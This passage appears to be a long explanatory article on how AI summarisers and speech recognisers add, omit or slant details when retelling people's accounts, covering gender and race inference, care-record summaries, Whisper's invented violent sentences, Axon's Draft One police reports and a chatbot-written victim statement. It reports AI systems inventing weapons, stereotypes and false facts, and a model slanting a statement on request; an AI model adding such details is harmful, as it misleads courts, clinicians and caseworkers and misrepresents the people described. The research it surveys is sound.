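Sometimes the models removed a gender instead. For example, Gemini changed "he" to "they" when retelling a text about a male hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the gender was unexpected for the job or the job had no strong gender stereotype. People who retell a story, by contrast, often keep its surprising details.

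Models don't always default to the masculine. In *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of fiction, a model assigned genders to neutral words such as "person" and chose the masculine about twice as often as the feminine. But in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT wrote 40 stories about a "person" and used "she" in 22, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in 3. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show a feminine default either.

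The details a model adds can depend more on the subject of the text than on any general default. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which seven models invented patient records for 20 diseases. In four of the models, the balance of men and women differed significantly from the real one for every disease except preeclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a similar evaluation in which GPT-4 wrote stereotyped descriptions of patients that didn't reflect the variety of people with each condition. A model that invents a patient has no account to follow and has to choose some characteristics. These experiments therefore suggest which gender or race a model might add to a real patient's account, but not how often it would do so.

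### Guesses about the user

In the hunting story, the model seems to have inferred the writer's gender from a hobby. Researchers use the term *implicit personalisation* for a model adapting its answers to characteristics it has inferred about the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied this in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using 14,000 scripted conversations in which a user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or remarks by friends. Some conversations contained only neutral topics, such as bread or watching films, while others included things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup or beer.

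The researchers tested three open models using *probes*, simple programs trained to read a characteristic of the user from a model's internal numbers. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes, so these figures don't measure how often a guess would appear in the model's replies.

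When the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and the story included Korean street food and K-pop. The user had worded the request as if Llama already knew their culture, which encouraged it to guess.

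Stating a characteristic did not always stop the models from guessing it. If users first gave their gender and then discussed hobbies typical of another gender, Gemma mentioned that other gender in 8% to 26% more of its answers to indirect requests. The probes suggested that Llama sometimes made the same mistake internally, for up to 39% of users.

None of these tasks was a retelling, and the scripts raised six stereotyped topics in a row, which few real users would do. Still, the results offer a plausible explanation for "himself" in the hunting story. They also suggest that asking a model whether it knows the teller's gender does not reliably predict whether it will add one.

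### Care records about men and women

Official records usually state a person's gender, so a model doesn't have to infer it, but the stated gender may still affect the rest of the summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Rickman used Llama 3 to write a version of each description with the opposite gender. The study excluded pairs whose corresponding sentences differed in length, and descriptions that would make no sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

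Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma did.

| Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The difference in physical health terms is less than 5%, but some individual words differ far more. "Text" is more common in the women's summaries because Gemma often began them by describing the document, which shifts the emphasis without changing any fact. For example, it wrote "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" for the woman and "Mr Smith has care needs" for the man.

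In other pairs, Gemma left out details. One man's summary included his hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but the woman's version had only "subsequent health complications". In another pair, about an 84-year-old living alone, Gemma described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as independent "despite her limitations". A care manager who read only these summaries would probably visit the man first.

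Such differences could also arise if a model added illnesses to the men's summaries. Rickman therefore searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked whether the original contained them. In about 1.6 million possible cases, only 18 terms were added, 11 of them for women and 7 for men. This is strong evidence that the differences in diagnoses came from leaving illnesses out.

The check does not cover other kinds of addition, such as judgements of character. BART's summary for one woman ended with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was missing from the man's version. The remark may come from the record, in which case BART left it out for the man. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few uses to rule out chance.

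Changing a patient's gender also changes the wording, and any change in wording can affect a model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested this with GPT-2, a much older model, and 50 descriptions of patients in pain. Rephrasing a description or adding a sentence before it affected the model's answers at least as much as changing the patient's race or gender did. Rickman made no such comparison. The method found no differences in Llama 3, so it doesn't find bias in every model, but this result doesn't show how much a harmless rewording would have changed Gemma's summaries.

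*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* mentions an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT 100 records of patients with HIV four times, changing only the race. They compared the resulting texts by sentiment, subjectivity and ease of reading. These measures can't identify invented details, because such a detail could change all three scores or none of them.

### Life stories of Black and white Americans

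English pronouns don't indicate race, so a summary can easily leave it out. A model may still describe people differently because of their race, whether it infers their race from their words or someone states it. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) examined this using 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. The relevant part of each interview was about 3,500 words long.

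Three small open models summarised interviews, writing five to seven sentences on how the interviewee finds meaning in life and then listing the interviewee's core values. Each model summarised every interview five times without being told who was speaking, then did the same again with a sentence added to the prompt giving the interviewee's race and gender, such as "The interviewee is a Black man."

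When this sentence identified the person as a Black man, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often among his values. Stating the person's identity made Llama 3.1 8B mention "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. These shifts in emphasis can't be due to what the person said, because the interview was the same each time. But the researchers did not test a neutral extra sentence, so part of the shifts might come from the longer prompt.

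Comparisons between groups are harder to interpret when the prompt doesn't state anyone's identity. For example, the models listed faith more often for Black participants, but they may only have been reporting what people said, since 43% of the Black participants had described themselves as very religious, compared with 11% of the white participants.

Three psychology students who worked with the interviews in their own research also read eight of them in full, two each from Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They rated each summary's accuracy from 1 to 4 and noted whether it used a stereotype.

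| Ratings | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black / white people | 2.92 / 3.33 | 2.88 / 2.54 | 2.71 / 2.71 |
| Accuracy, women / men | 3.54 / 2.71 | 2.96 / 2.46 | 2.92 / 2.50 |
| Racial stereotype, Black / white people | 21% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% |
| Gender stereotype, women / men | 8% / 33% | 8% / 25% | 12% / 33% |

The raters found racial stereotypes only in summaries about Black people, and more gender stereotypes about men than about women. They also rated the summaries of women's stories as more accurate, whichever model had written them. Accuracy did not differ consistently by race. Each combination of race and gender included only two people, so one unusual interview could account for much of any difference. The raters gave the same score in 58% of cases, which is moderate agreement (0.44 after correcting for chance).

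A model can produce a stereotype in a summary by selecting true facts as well as by adding details. In one example, the model added an emotion that the person hadn't mentioned and that fits a hostile stereotype. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and the model summarized this as "hatred for white people". The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

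The raters complained more consistently about omissions. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, but the summaries did not mention it. Summaries of another interview repeatedly left out a brother's death. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models avoid such subjects. The prompt may also have contributed, since asking how someone finds meaning in life invites an uplifting answer. A few sentences also can't cover everything in a long interview.

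An omission can also create a false claim. One man described early success at school and a later slide into addiction, which he connected with his family. Every reference to addiction in one summary had a basis in the interview, but the summary left out his success and wrongly stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction.

The study has no score for omissions because the researchers discarded two questions about completeness. The raters had mistakenly thought that the summaries covered the entire interviews. The researchers also removed written comments affected by this misunderstanding, and still found complaints about missing events throughout the remaining comments.

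Subbiah and colleagues describe many of the shifts they measured as small, and think some of the models may still be good enough for practical use. They also suggest that larger models may be more biased, since the raters found fewer stereotypes in the smallest model's summaries. For gender stereotypes, however, the two Llama models differed only slightly (21% against 17%), and both models are tiny by current standards. The researchers could not test the leading commercial models because their agreement for using the interviews allowed only open models on secure hardware.

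## Violence, weapons and motives in transcripts and official statements

People often give their accounts aloud, and a speech recogniser has to turn the recording into text before a language model can summarise it. Besides mishearing words, some recognisers add whole sentences that nobody spoke, and a few of these mention violence, a weapon or someone's race.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

The best-studied example is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in spring 2023 for their paper *Careless Whisper* (2024). The recordings came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales.

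The researchers transcribed every recording twice, then looked for passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than the real speech. They checked these passages by hand and found invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained such text, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. The largest harmful group, 19%, covered violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes. Another 13% contained false names, relationships or illnesses.

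| What the speaker was describing | Part of what Whisper added |
|---|---|
| A boy taking an umbrella | "I'm sure he didn't have a terror knife", "he killed a number of people" |
| A call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat | "a socked, blood-soaked stroller" |
| Being scared of the traffic | "some men are homeless" |
| Two girls and a lady | "which were Black" |
| Bread and peanut butter | "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." |

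The example about race comes from *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), a news report on the same research. Schellmann was also one of the researchers.

A transcript presents every word as the speaker's own, unlike a summary, which is understood to be someone else's version. If a transcript includes a knife that the speaker never mentioned, a language model can summarise the transcript accurately and still repeat the error. Checking the summary against the transcript won't reveal the mistake, because the knife appears in both, so the transcript has to be checked against the recording.

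The recordings lasted about ten seconds on average, and Whisper is more likely to invent text somewhere in a longer conversation. If each ten-second stretch independently has a 1.4% chance of producing invented text, a 15-minute conversation has about a 72% chance of containing some (1 − 0.986⁹⁰). Inventions probably cluster in recordings with long pauses, which would lower this figure. But Burke and Schellmann mention a researcher who found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings.

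### Why pauses trigger them

Whisper has an encoder that turns sound into numbers and a decoder that uses these numbers to write text one token at a time. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder as a language model guided by the sound. When the sound contains little or no speech, the decoder relies on what it has learned about text and writes something fluent.

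As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a stretch of sound contains no speech, and by default it discards the text if this probability is above 0.6. However, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, point out that the same decoder produces both the text and the estimate. A decoder that produces words from noise may therefore also classify the noise as speech.

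The results from Koenecke and colleagues fit this explanation. On average, 41% of a recording by a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings by people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. When the researchers considered several characteristics at once, long silences and high word counts each made invented text more likely. The speaker's race and gender had no clear effect, though only 27 of the speakers were African American. Silence is only part of the explanation, since it took up only slightly more of the recordings with invented text (29%) than of those without (26%).

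### Scripts or stock phrases

An invented knife in a transcript might come from a script for violent events, or it might be text that was common in Whisper's training data. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, such as animal noises, machines and silence, to find out what it writes when there is no account to transcribe. Whisper wrote words for 40% of the recordings.

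Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of these outputs, and the ten most common made up half. Others included "subtitles by the amara org community". Barański and colleagues attribute many of these phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Whisper often wrote something different when the researchers cut the same recording to another length, so the particular noise seems to matter little.

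"Thanks for watching" is typical of online videos, which often end with it, rather than of the events people describe. So a script for how robberies usually go can't explain why the phrase appears after an account of a robbery.

About a third of the outputs in this experiment occurred only once, so stock phrases don't account for all of them. Koenecke and colleagues probably found more of these unusual texts because they looked for differences between two runs, so they could miss a phrase that Whisper added in the same place both times.

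Some of their examples look like script-filling. After a mention of bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a mixing bowl in one run and an egg wash in the other. Both belong in a recipe, though neither has much to do with a peanut butter sandwich. After a remark about a firefighter, it added a worker who suffered "critical shock", which would suit a news report about a rescue.

The violent additions are harder to explain by ordinary scripts, because a boy who takes an umbrella doesn't usually kill anyone. The sentence about the knife is a denial that he had one, which counting the word "knife" wouldn't show. These texts read more like fragments of other stories than details likely to belong to the speaker's story.

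The comment about homeless men is closer to a stereotype, because it links a disadvantaged group to someone's fear. "Which were Black" adds race to a description that didn't mention it. But neither example shows that Whisper makes such additions more often in some contexts. Testing this would require recordings of people describing both crimes and harmless events, with similar pauses in each. The interviews in the study were mostly about harmless subjects, so they can't show how often Whisper would add a weapon to an account of a robbery.

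### How much newer methods help

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings again, and only 12 still produced invented text. They attribute the improvement to updates OpenAI made the month before. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had selected these recordings for their errors, and some errors would have disappeared by chance on a second run. In a random sample of 250 recordings from the whole collection, they found one new invention, about a woman called Dorothy Maxwell.

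They also tried the 187 recordings on systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But Whisper had failed on these recordings, and another system might fail on different ones. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other recognisers on a set of noises and found that they wrote text for 25% to 36% of them. The paper's proposed system did so for 4.5%.

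Several groups have tried to fix Whisper. Barański and colleagues used a separate program to cut stretches without speech from the audio before transcription. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, changed the encoder's internal numbers during transcription, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder's. Zolkepli retrained the model.

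| Study | Recordings | Invented text before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Speech with noises added before or after it | 21.3% | 0.2% |
| Aparin and colleagues | No speech | 86.9% | 27.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | No speech | 31.3% | 3.7% |
| Zolkepli | Quiet rooms | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Zolkepli | Other real recordings without a voice | 99.9% | 47.8% |

The rows aren't comparable, because the studies used different sounds and counted different things as errors. Barański and colleagues, for instance, counted only endless repetition and phrases on their list of common inventions, so they would not have counted an unusual sentence about a knife.

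*Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% on recordings without speech, with no loss of accuracy on real speech. Other repairs lose some real speech, which serves a witness no better than adding invented words. The method in the third row discards between 0.4% and 10% of real speech, depending on the model and the test. Zolkepli examined a version of Whisper that another group had retrained to stay silent when it heard noise. It wrote words for only 17% of the quiet-room recordings, but it correctly transcribed only 41% of short phrases spoken by a computer-generated voice, compared with 70% for the original.

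Zolkepli's own solution was to train the model on both noise-only recordings with empty transcripts and recordings of a computer-generated voice saying "thank you for watching" or another of the stock phrases. Afterwards, the model also recognised 83% of the spoken phrases, more than before. But most people who use Whisper don't have this version. In September 2026, users were still downloading one of the standard versions about 4.6 million times a month.

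### Notes of medical and other interviews

Ambient scribes, which write up medical consultations, can contain a speech recogniser like Whisper. Burke and Schellmann reported in 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using one such tool, made by Nabla, and that Nabla estimated the tool had transcribed seven million visits. Nabla told them it knew that Whisper could produce words nobody had said and was working to reduce the problem. But its tool erased the audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the note had no recording to check.

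Published error rates, such as the one that Asgari and colleagues found for clinical notes, can miss errors made by the speech recogniser. Many such studies check the notes against the transcript, so a drug that the recogniser invented counts as supported. Whisper once wrote "hyperactivated antibiotics", which don't exist. A doctor would probably notice that mistake, but an invented dose of a real drug would be more dangerous.

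In social work, the evidence comes mainly from social workers, who have told researchers about errors they caught, such as false reports of suicidal thoughts. No one seems to have counted the invented details in AI notes of asylum interviews. Such counts would be especially useful because officials compare what an applicant says on different occasions, and a weapon added to the first record could make a truthful second account look inconsistent.

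### How a body camera recording becomes a police report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One that writes police reports. According to the digital rights group EFF, the program uses a variant of ChatGPT and works only from the words on the camera's recording, not the video. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, add what is missing and sign a statement that they have reviewed it.

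The program can't use the video, so it misses anything that people saw but didn't mention. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts a suspect who reached toward his waistband with one who reached into it. Only the second description suggests that he was going for a gun. If the officer on the recording shouts "He's reaching!", the words fit both descriptions, so a model that writes a full sentence has to choose one or use vaguer wording.

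Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a 2024 memo from Seattle prosecutors about a Draft One report that placed an officer at a crime scene he or she had never attended. Several officers often attend the same scene, which makes the addition plausible but doesn't establish why the program made it. The prosecutors stopped accepting reports that police had written with AI.

To measure how often this happens, a researcher would need the recording, the program's first draft and the final report. EFF concluded that Axon had designed Draft One so that nobody, whether police chief or independent researcher, could meaningfully audit its use. Axon designed the program not to keep the first draft, so if the final report mentions a knife that isn't on the recording, an outsider can't tell whether the program added it or the officer saw it. An officer may properly add details that the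 camera's microphone could not pick up. According to Criminal Legal News, some departments can't identify which of their reports began as AI drafts.

### What Axon's own studies measured

Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes tests on 382 sample reports. In one test, the company changed only the word for the suspect's race in each transcript, so that the person who stole a purse was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A fifth version was neutral. Axon then checked whether each report agreed with the transcript and contained all the relevant facts, and counted the incriminating words it used about the suspect. It found no statistically significant difference between the versions on any of these measures.

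This is the right kind of comparison, because the counterfactual versions differ only in race. But 382 reports per version are too few to detect small differences in rare errors. Suppose the program added a weapon to 2% of the reports about white suspects (about 8) and 3% of those about Black suspects (about 11). No standard test could distinguish that difference from chance. If the rate for Black suspects were 6% (about 23), the difference would be clear. Axon's post gives neither the error rates nor the range of differences consistent with the data, so readers can't tell how large a bias the test could have missed.

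Axon also sells the product and chose the sample. A vendor's study can still be correct, but outsiders would need the reports to check it. Stanley (2026) raises a further conflict of interest in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. A company that sells report-writing software and other police equipment may want the reports to leave out that equipment or show it in a good light. This would mostly involve omission and emphasis, and Stanley describes it as a risk rather than something that has happened in Draft One.

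In a second test, Axon used transcripts that did not mention race and took race from other fields in the police record. It again found no significant difference in the same three measures. The post doesn't separately report whether the program ever added a person's race when the transcript did not mention it.

Axon also had 24 experts rate 120 finished police reports from 1 to 5. Officers had written half of them alone, and the other half had started as Draft One drafts, but the experts weren't told which were which. The Draft One reports scored higher for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon concludes that they are as good as reports that officers wrote alone on the last three measures, but such a small sample could miss a real difference.

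The larger problem for studying additions is that experts rated how well the reports read as reports, and the post doesn't mention any comparison with the recordings. Its definition of completeness includes "specific details that contribute to a comprehensive understanding of the scene", so an invented knife could raise the score. The officers had also edited the drafts before the experts rated them, so the ratings reflect the work of both the program and the officers.

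According to the post, Axon prevents embellishment by "turning off creativity" in the model. This probably refers to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. At the lowest temperature, the model always picks the most likely one. That prevents some strange additions but not stereotyped ones, which are likely by definition. Koenecke and colleagues left Whisper at its default temperature of 0, and its transcripts still contained invented sentences.

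### The frog

Draft One also produced the Utah report in which an officer turned into a frog, according to local television coverage that SmarterArticles cites. The program treated words from a film playing in the background, *The Princess and the Frog*, as part of the incident. In the older terms for summarisation errors, this is an intrinsic hallucination, because it misuses material from the source. The case is evidence that the program can't reliably separate background speech from the incident, but not that it fills gaps with typical details, since no schema for police work includes an officer turning into a frog. An instruction to add nothing of its own would not have prevented the error.

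### A victim statement written to order

In England, an officer asked a chatbot to slant a victim's account in the case of *R v Jerome Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 22 September 2026. The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) write in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that Gibson had admitted causing serious injury, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property. A victim in such a case can make a personal statement about how the crime affected them, which the judge may consider when sentencing.

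The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", with a focus on the knife. The officer also quoted the sentencing guideline and asked for the statement to meet the category for higher harm. The officer wanted to get the highest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep".

Gibson, who had received 44 months in prison, cited the statement in his appeal. The Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that nobody should rely on a statement prepared like this in a criminal case. But it found that the sentencing judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied on only two facts from the statement: that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim had feared he meant to kill her. The court was satisfied that Copilot had invented neither fact and that the statement had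 not increased the sentence, so it rejected this part of the appeal.

The case therefore shows a model slanting an account because someone told it to, not adding a detail unprompted. It resembles the roommate experiment by Tversky and Marsh, in which students who had to write a complaint chose different facts from the same story and made harsher judgements. The court's finding covers the two facts that mattered for sentencing, and Dolan and Hill don't report checking all the other details.

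How typical a detail is doesn't show whether a model added it. Many people would expect a balaclava and a fear of death in a knife attack, so a reader who suspected that the statement followed a script might well have wrongly picked out these two details as inventions. The court could determine whether they were invented because the interview existed separately from the statement.

Thorne (2026) reports in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that police forces in England and Wales were told in October to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Officers have long written statements for witnesses. Dolan and Hill stress that the statement must be the witness's own evidence and that the witness must read it, or hear it read, before signing. This gives the witness a chance to remove added details, if they notice them and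 feel able to object.

### Why someone did it

Motives are harder to check than weapons, because a recording can show what a person did but rarely why. Fiction makes motives easier to check, because the writer knows what a character was meant to feel or want. In *Reading Subtext* (2024), Subbiah and colleagues asked writers to judge GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summaries of their own unpublished short stories. All three models made faithfulness errors in more than half of their summaries and had trouble with the stories' unstated meaning.

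These models are long out of date, and the errors included much more than invented motives. Short stories also invite interpretation in a way that a statement to the police does not. The study is still useful because the writers themselves were the judges, and they know whether they intended a motive that another reader might find convincing.

A single verb can add a motive to an official document. Axon's test for incriminating words contrasts "fled" with "left". If a witness says only that a man left a building, a report that says he fled adds the claim that he was trying to escape. Axon counted such words to compare how its program treats people of different races, but the same count could show how often the program replaces a witness's neutral verb with one that implies a motive.

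A retelling can also present one person's belief about a motive as fact. In *Gibson*, the victim said she feared that the man intended to kill her, which is evidence of her fear. If a model wrote that he intended to kill her, it would attribute to him the intent required for attempted murder, a far more serious crime than those he had admitted. Ramnath and colleagues did find summaries that presented a speaker's claim as fact.

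## What repeated retelling does to an account

A victim's account is often retold more than once. A program may draft a police report from a recording, an officer may edit the draft, and another program may summarise the report for a prosecutor. Like the participants in the razor study, the people and programs late in this sequence have only the previous version, so they can't distinguish what the victim said from what was added later.

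### How a small bias adds up

Suppose each retelling of the station account has a 3% chance of adding a weapon, and no later retelling removes it. The chance that the account still has no weapon after ten retellings is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so about 26% of ten-retelling chains end with a weapon. A researcher who tested only single retellings could easily miss this bias, because a sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing no added weapon.

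Retellers also drop details. Let *a* be the chance that a retelling adds a weapon to a version without one, and *r* the chance that it removes the weapon from a version that has one. In a long chain, the probability *p* that a version contains a weapon settles where gains and losses balance:

a(1 − p) = rp, so p = a / (a + r)

If *a* is 3%, *p* is 75% when *r* is 1% but only 10% when *r* is 27%. The original account doesn't appear in the formula, so a chain that began with an armed robbery would end with the same probability as one that began with an unarmed robbery. The end of a long chain therefore depends on what the retellers tend to expect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that psychologists use chains to measure such expectations, for example about musical rhythm.

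### Gender stereotypes in a story about a dinner

In an experiment, Kashima (2000) had people pass on a story about a couple, Sarah and James, who are expecting James's boss for dinner. Some details fit gender stereotypes, such as James hoping for a promotion and Sarah having her hair done. Others go against them, such as James vacuuming and arranging flowers, or Sarah going drinking with friends and leaving him to whip the cream for dessert.

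Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) describe Kashima's experiment in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. Early in the chains, people kept more of the details that went against the stereotypes, which agrees with other evidence that people remember surprises well. Over the chains as a whole, however, the details that fit the stereotypes survived better. If Kashima had stopped after one retelling, the experiment would have suggested the opposite.

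Later work by Lyons and Kashima (2006) suggests that the bias comes from what people want to communicate rather than what they remember. Someone may remember that James arranged the flowers but leave it out because it seems irrelevant.

### The same story in ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave Kashima's story to the version of ChatGPT available on 9 January 2023. They asked for a shorter version and allowed it to omit information. Then they gave it its own summary with the same request, and repeated this once. They ran five chains, which produced 15 summaries. They kept the chains short because most of the change in earlier trials had happened in the first step.

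To score the summaries, a coder divided the original into short statements and marked which ones each summary contained. A second coder, who didn't know the predictions, repeated the work. ChatGPT kept a larger share of the statements that fit gender stereotypes than of those that went against them, a statistically significant difference of about 6 percentage points. The story contains 19 statements of the first kind and 16 of the second, so this amounts to about one statement per summary. Unlike Kashima's participants, ChatGPT showed this difference from the first retelling.

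The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT kept stereotyped details, not that it added them. An added detail, such as Sarah wearing an apron, would not have changed the score. ChatGPT may also have kept some of the stereotyped details because of the plot, since they include the boss's visit and the hoped-for promotion, which a summary needs in order to make sense. Swapping the names throughout the story would have tested this. If ChatGPT had then kept Sarah's promotion and dropped James's haircut, the plot would explain the result better than the stereotype.

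The gender effect was the smallest of the five that Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested, and the threat effect was the largest. When ChatGPT had to choose which facts about a product to pass on to a friend, it favored warnings of injury over other facts by 52 percentage points. This suggests that a knife would rarely drop out of a story once a model had added it, so *r* would be small.

One of the other experiments comes closer to measuring additions. It used a story about a young woman's trip abroad, in which eight details could be read as good or bad. For example, she sees "a young man take an old woman's bag", which could mean he is helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such details negatively, as people had done in the original study. A summary that calls the man a thief adds a crime that the story leaves uncertain. However, the result combines this detail with the seven others,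 including meat with an unusual flavour and a remark about the state of an aeroplane toilet, so it does not show how often the summaries added a crime.

### Retellings that stop changing

Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with people in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. They used 116 short stories written by people, and chains of retellings in which three people in turn had read a version and retold it on the next page. They gave ChatGPT the same stories and instructions, using different accounts so that it couldn't see the earlier versions. ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in the first retelling and changed little after that. In the human chains, 55% to 60% of the words and concepts were new at every step.

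One of the stories is about a lonely older man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He likes to talk politics with his neighbours, who aren't interested and tell him that they have work to do. In the human chain, the grandchild became a grandson in the first retelling and was ill by the second. The second person also wrote that the couple argue so much about politics that the wife prefers to be with her grandson. This invented motive connects the man's interest in politics with his wife's absences, which the original leaves separate. Some of Bartlett's readers made similar connections.

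ChatGPT made none of these additions, but it wrote that the neighbours decline to talk "due to work", which presents their excuse as the real reason. This error remained in all three retellings.

The comparison is not quite equal, because ChatGPT had the text in its input while the people relied on memory. New words also include harmless synonyms, so the 55% to 60% is not a rate of additions. Still, the finding matters for the calculation with the 3% chance, which assumed that every retelling is equally risky. If a model makes nearly all its changes in the first retelling, most of the risk is there, and later versions will mostly copy whatever it added.

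### Chains of a hundred steps

Small models can keep changing a text for much longer. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked what share of the claims in each version were supported by the original. For news articles, that share fell four to five times as fast when they were translated through Thai as through French. In the hardest test, which combined four other languages and two models, it had fallen to about 5% by the tenth round.

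One of these texts reported that a lorry driver had to pay a fine after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. This is what happened to it when Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai:

| Round | Main events |
|---|---|
| 2 | A slab falls off the lorry and damages the car |
| 10 | A bus receives a $50,000 fine after a large rock falls off it |
| 50 | A bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |
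| 100 | A small car receives the compensation, and there is still an explosion |

Most of these changes are distortions, but the explosion is an addition. An explosion fits a dramatic accident, though one example can't show that models usually add such details. It also remained for the rest of the chain while the vehicle changed, as one would expect if threats tend to persist through retelling.

Mohamed and colleagues also told the models to rephrase 30 news articles in English while preserving the full meaning. Accuracy again declined, and it was still falling after 100 rounds. In the translation task, setting the temperature close to zero stopped most of the decline, but only after a slight loss in the first two rounds. A low temperature can therefore preserve early errors as well as prevent new ones.

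Instructions also affect how quickly a text changes. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reproduced an experiment in which a message passes along a chain of 15 copies of a model, each originally told to be as accurate as possible. Without this request, GPT-3.5's messages moved away from the original faster, across 100 chains with each set of instructions. Telling the model to be as inaccurate as possible made no significant further difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the two sets of instructions have the same effect.

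The researchers measured how similar in meaning each message was to the original. The score doesn't show whether details were added or left out, and adding only the words "with a knife" to a long report would barely change it. The researchers also gave six recent models the instructions from hundreds of simulated social experiments, and the models correctly identified the experiment in 65% of cases. A model that recognises the telephone game may distort a message because that is what happens in the game, and the result would then reveal little about how it retells a real account.

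### Shorter, more certain and more hopeful

A newer model behaved differently when it was free to leave things out. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on the important parts of a text 100 times, and ran 100 such chains for each text. One text was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts and phrases they tracked survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but half the chains lost the cautious phrases, such as "likely to increase", after a single step.

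By the end, the article had shrunk to about 50 words. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deleted information rather than replacing it with something generic, though their evidence is indirect because they looked only for the 26 original items and did not count new ones. The difference from the lorry story makes sense, because a translator has to name some vehicle in place of the lorry, even if the previous version is garbled, while someone passing on the important parts can leave the vehicle out. A chain of summaries may therefore add fewer details than a chain of translations or full rewrites.

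Dropping a cautious phrase can make an account false, even if the retelling adds no object or event. If the teller had written "I think he may have had something in his hand", a version without "I think" and "may" would state a suspicion as fact.

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this kind of change with ten short texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, as the model made cautious texts more certain and confident ones less so. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues had found something similar in earlier chains, where the positivity, toxicity and difficulty of texts moved towards stable values. As with the formula for the weapon, the end point depended much more on the model than on the original text.

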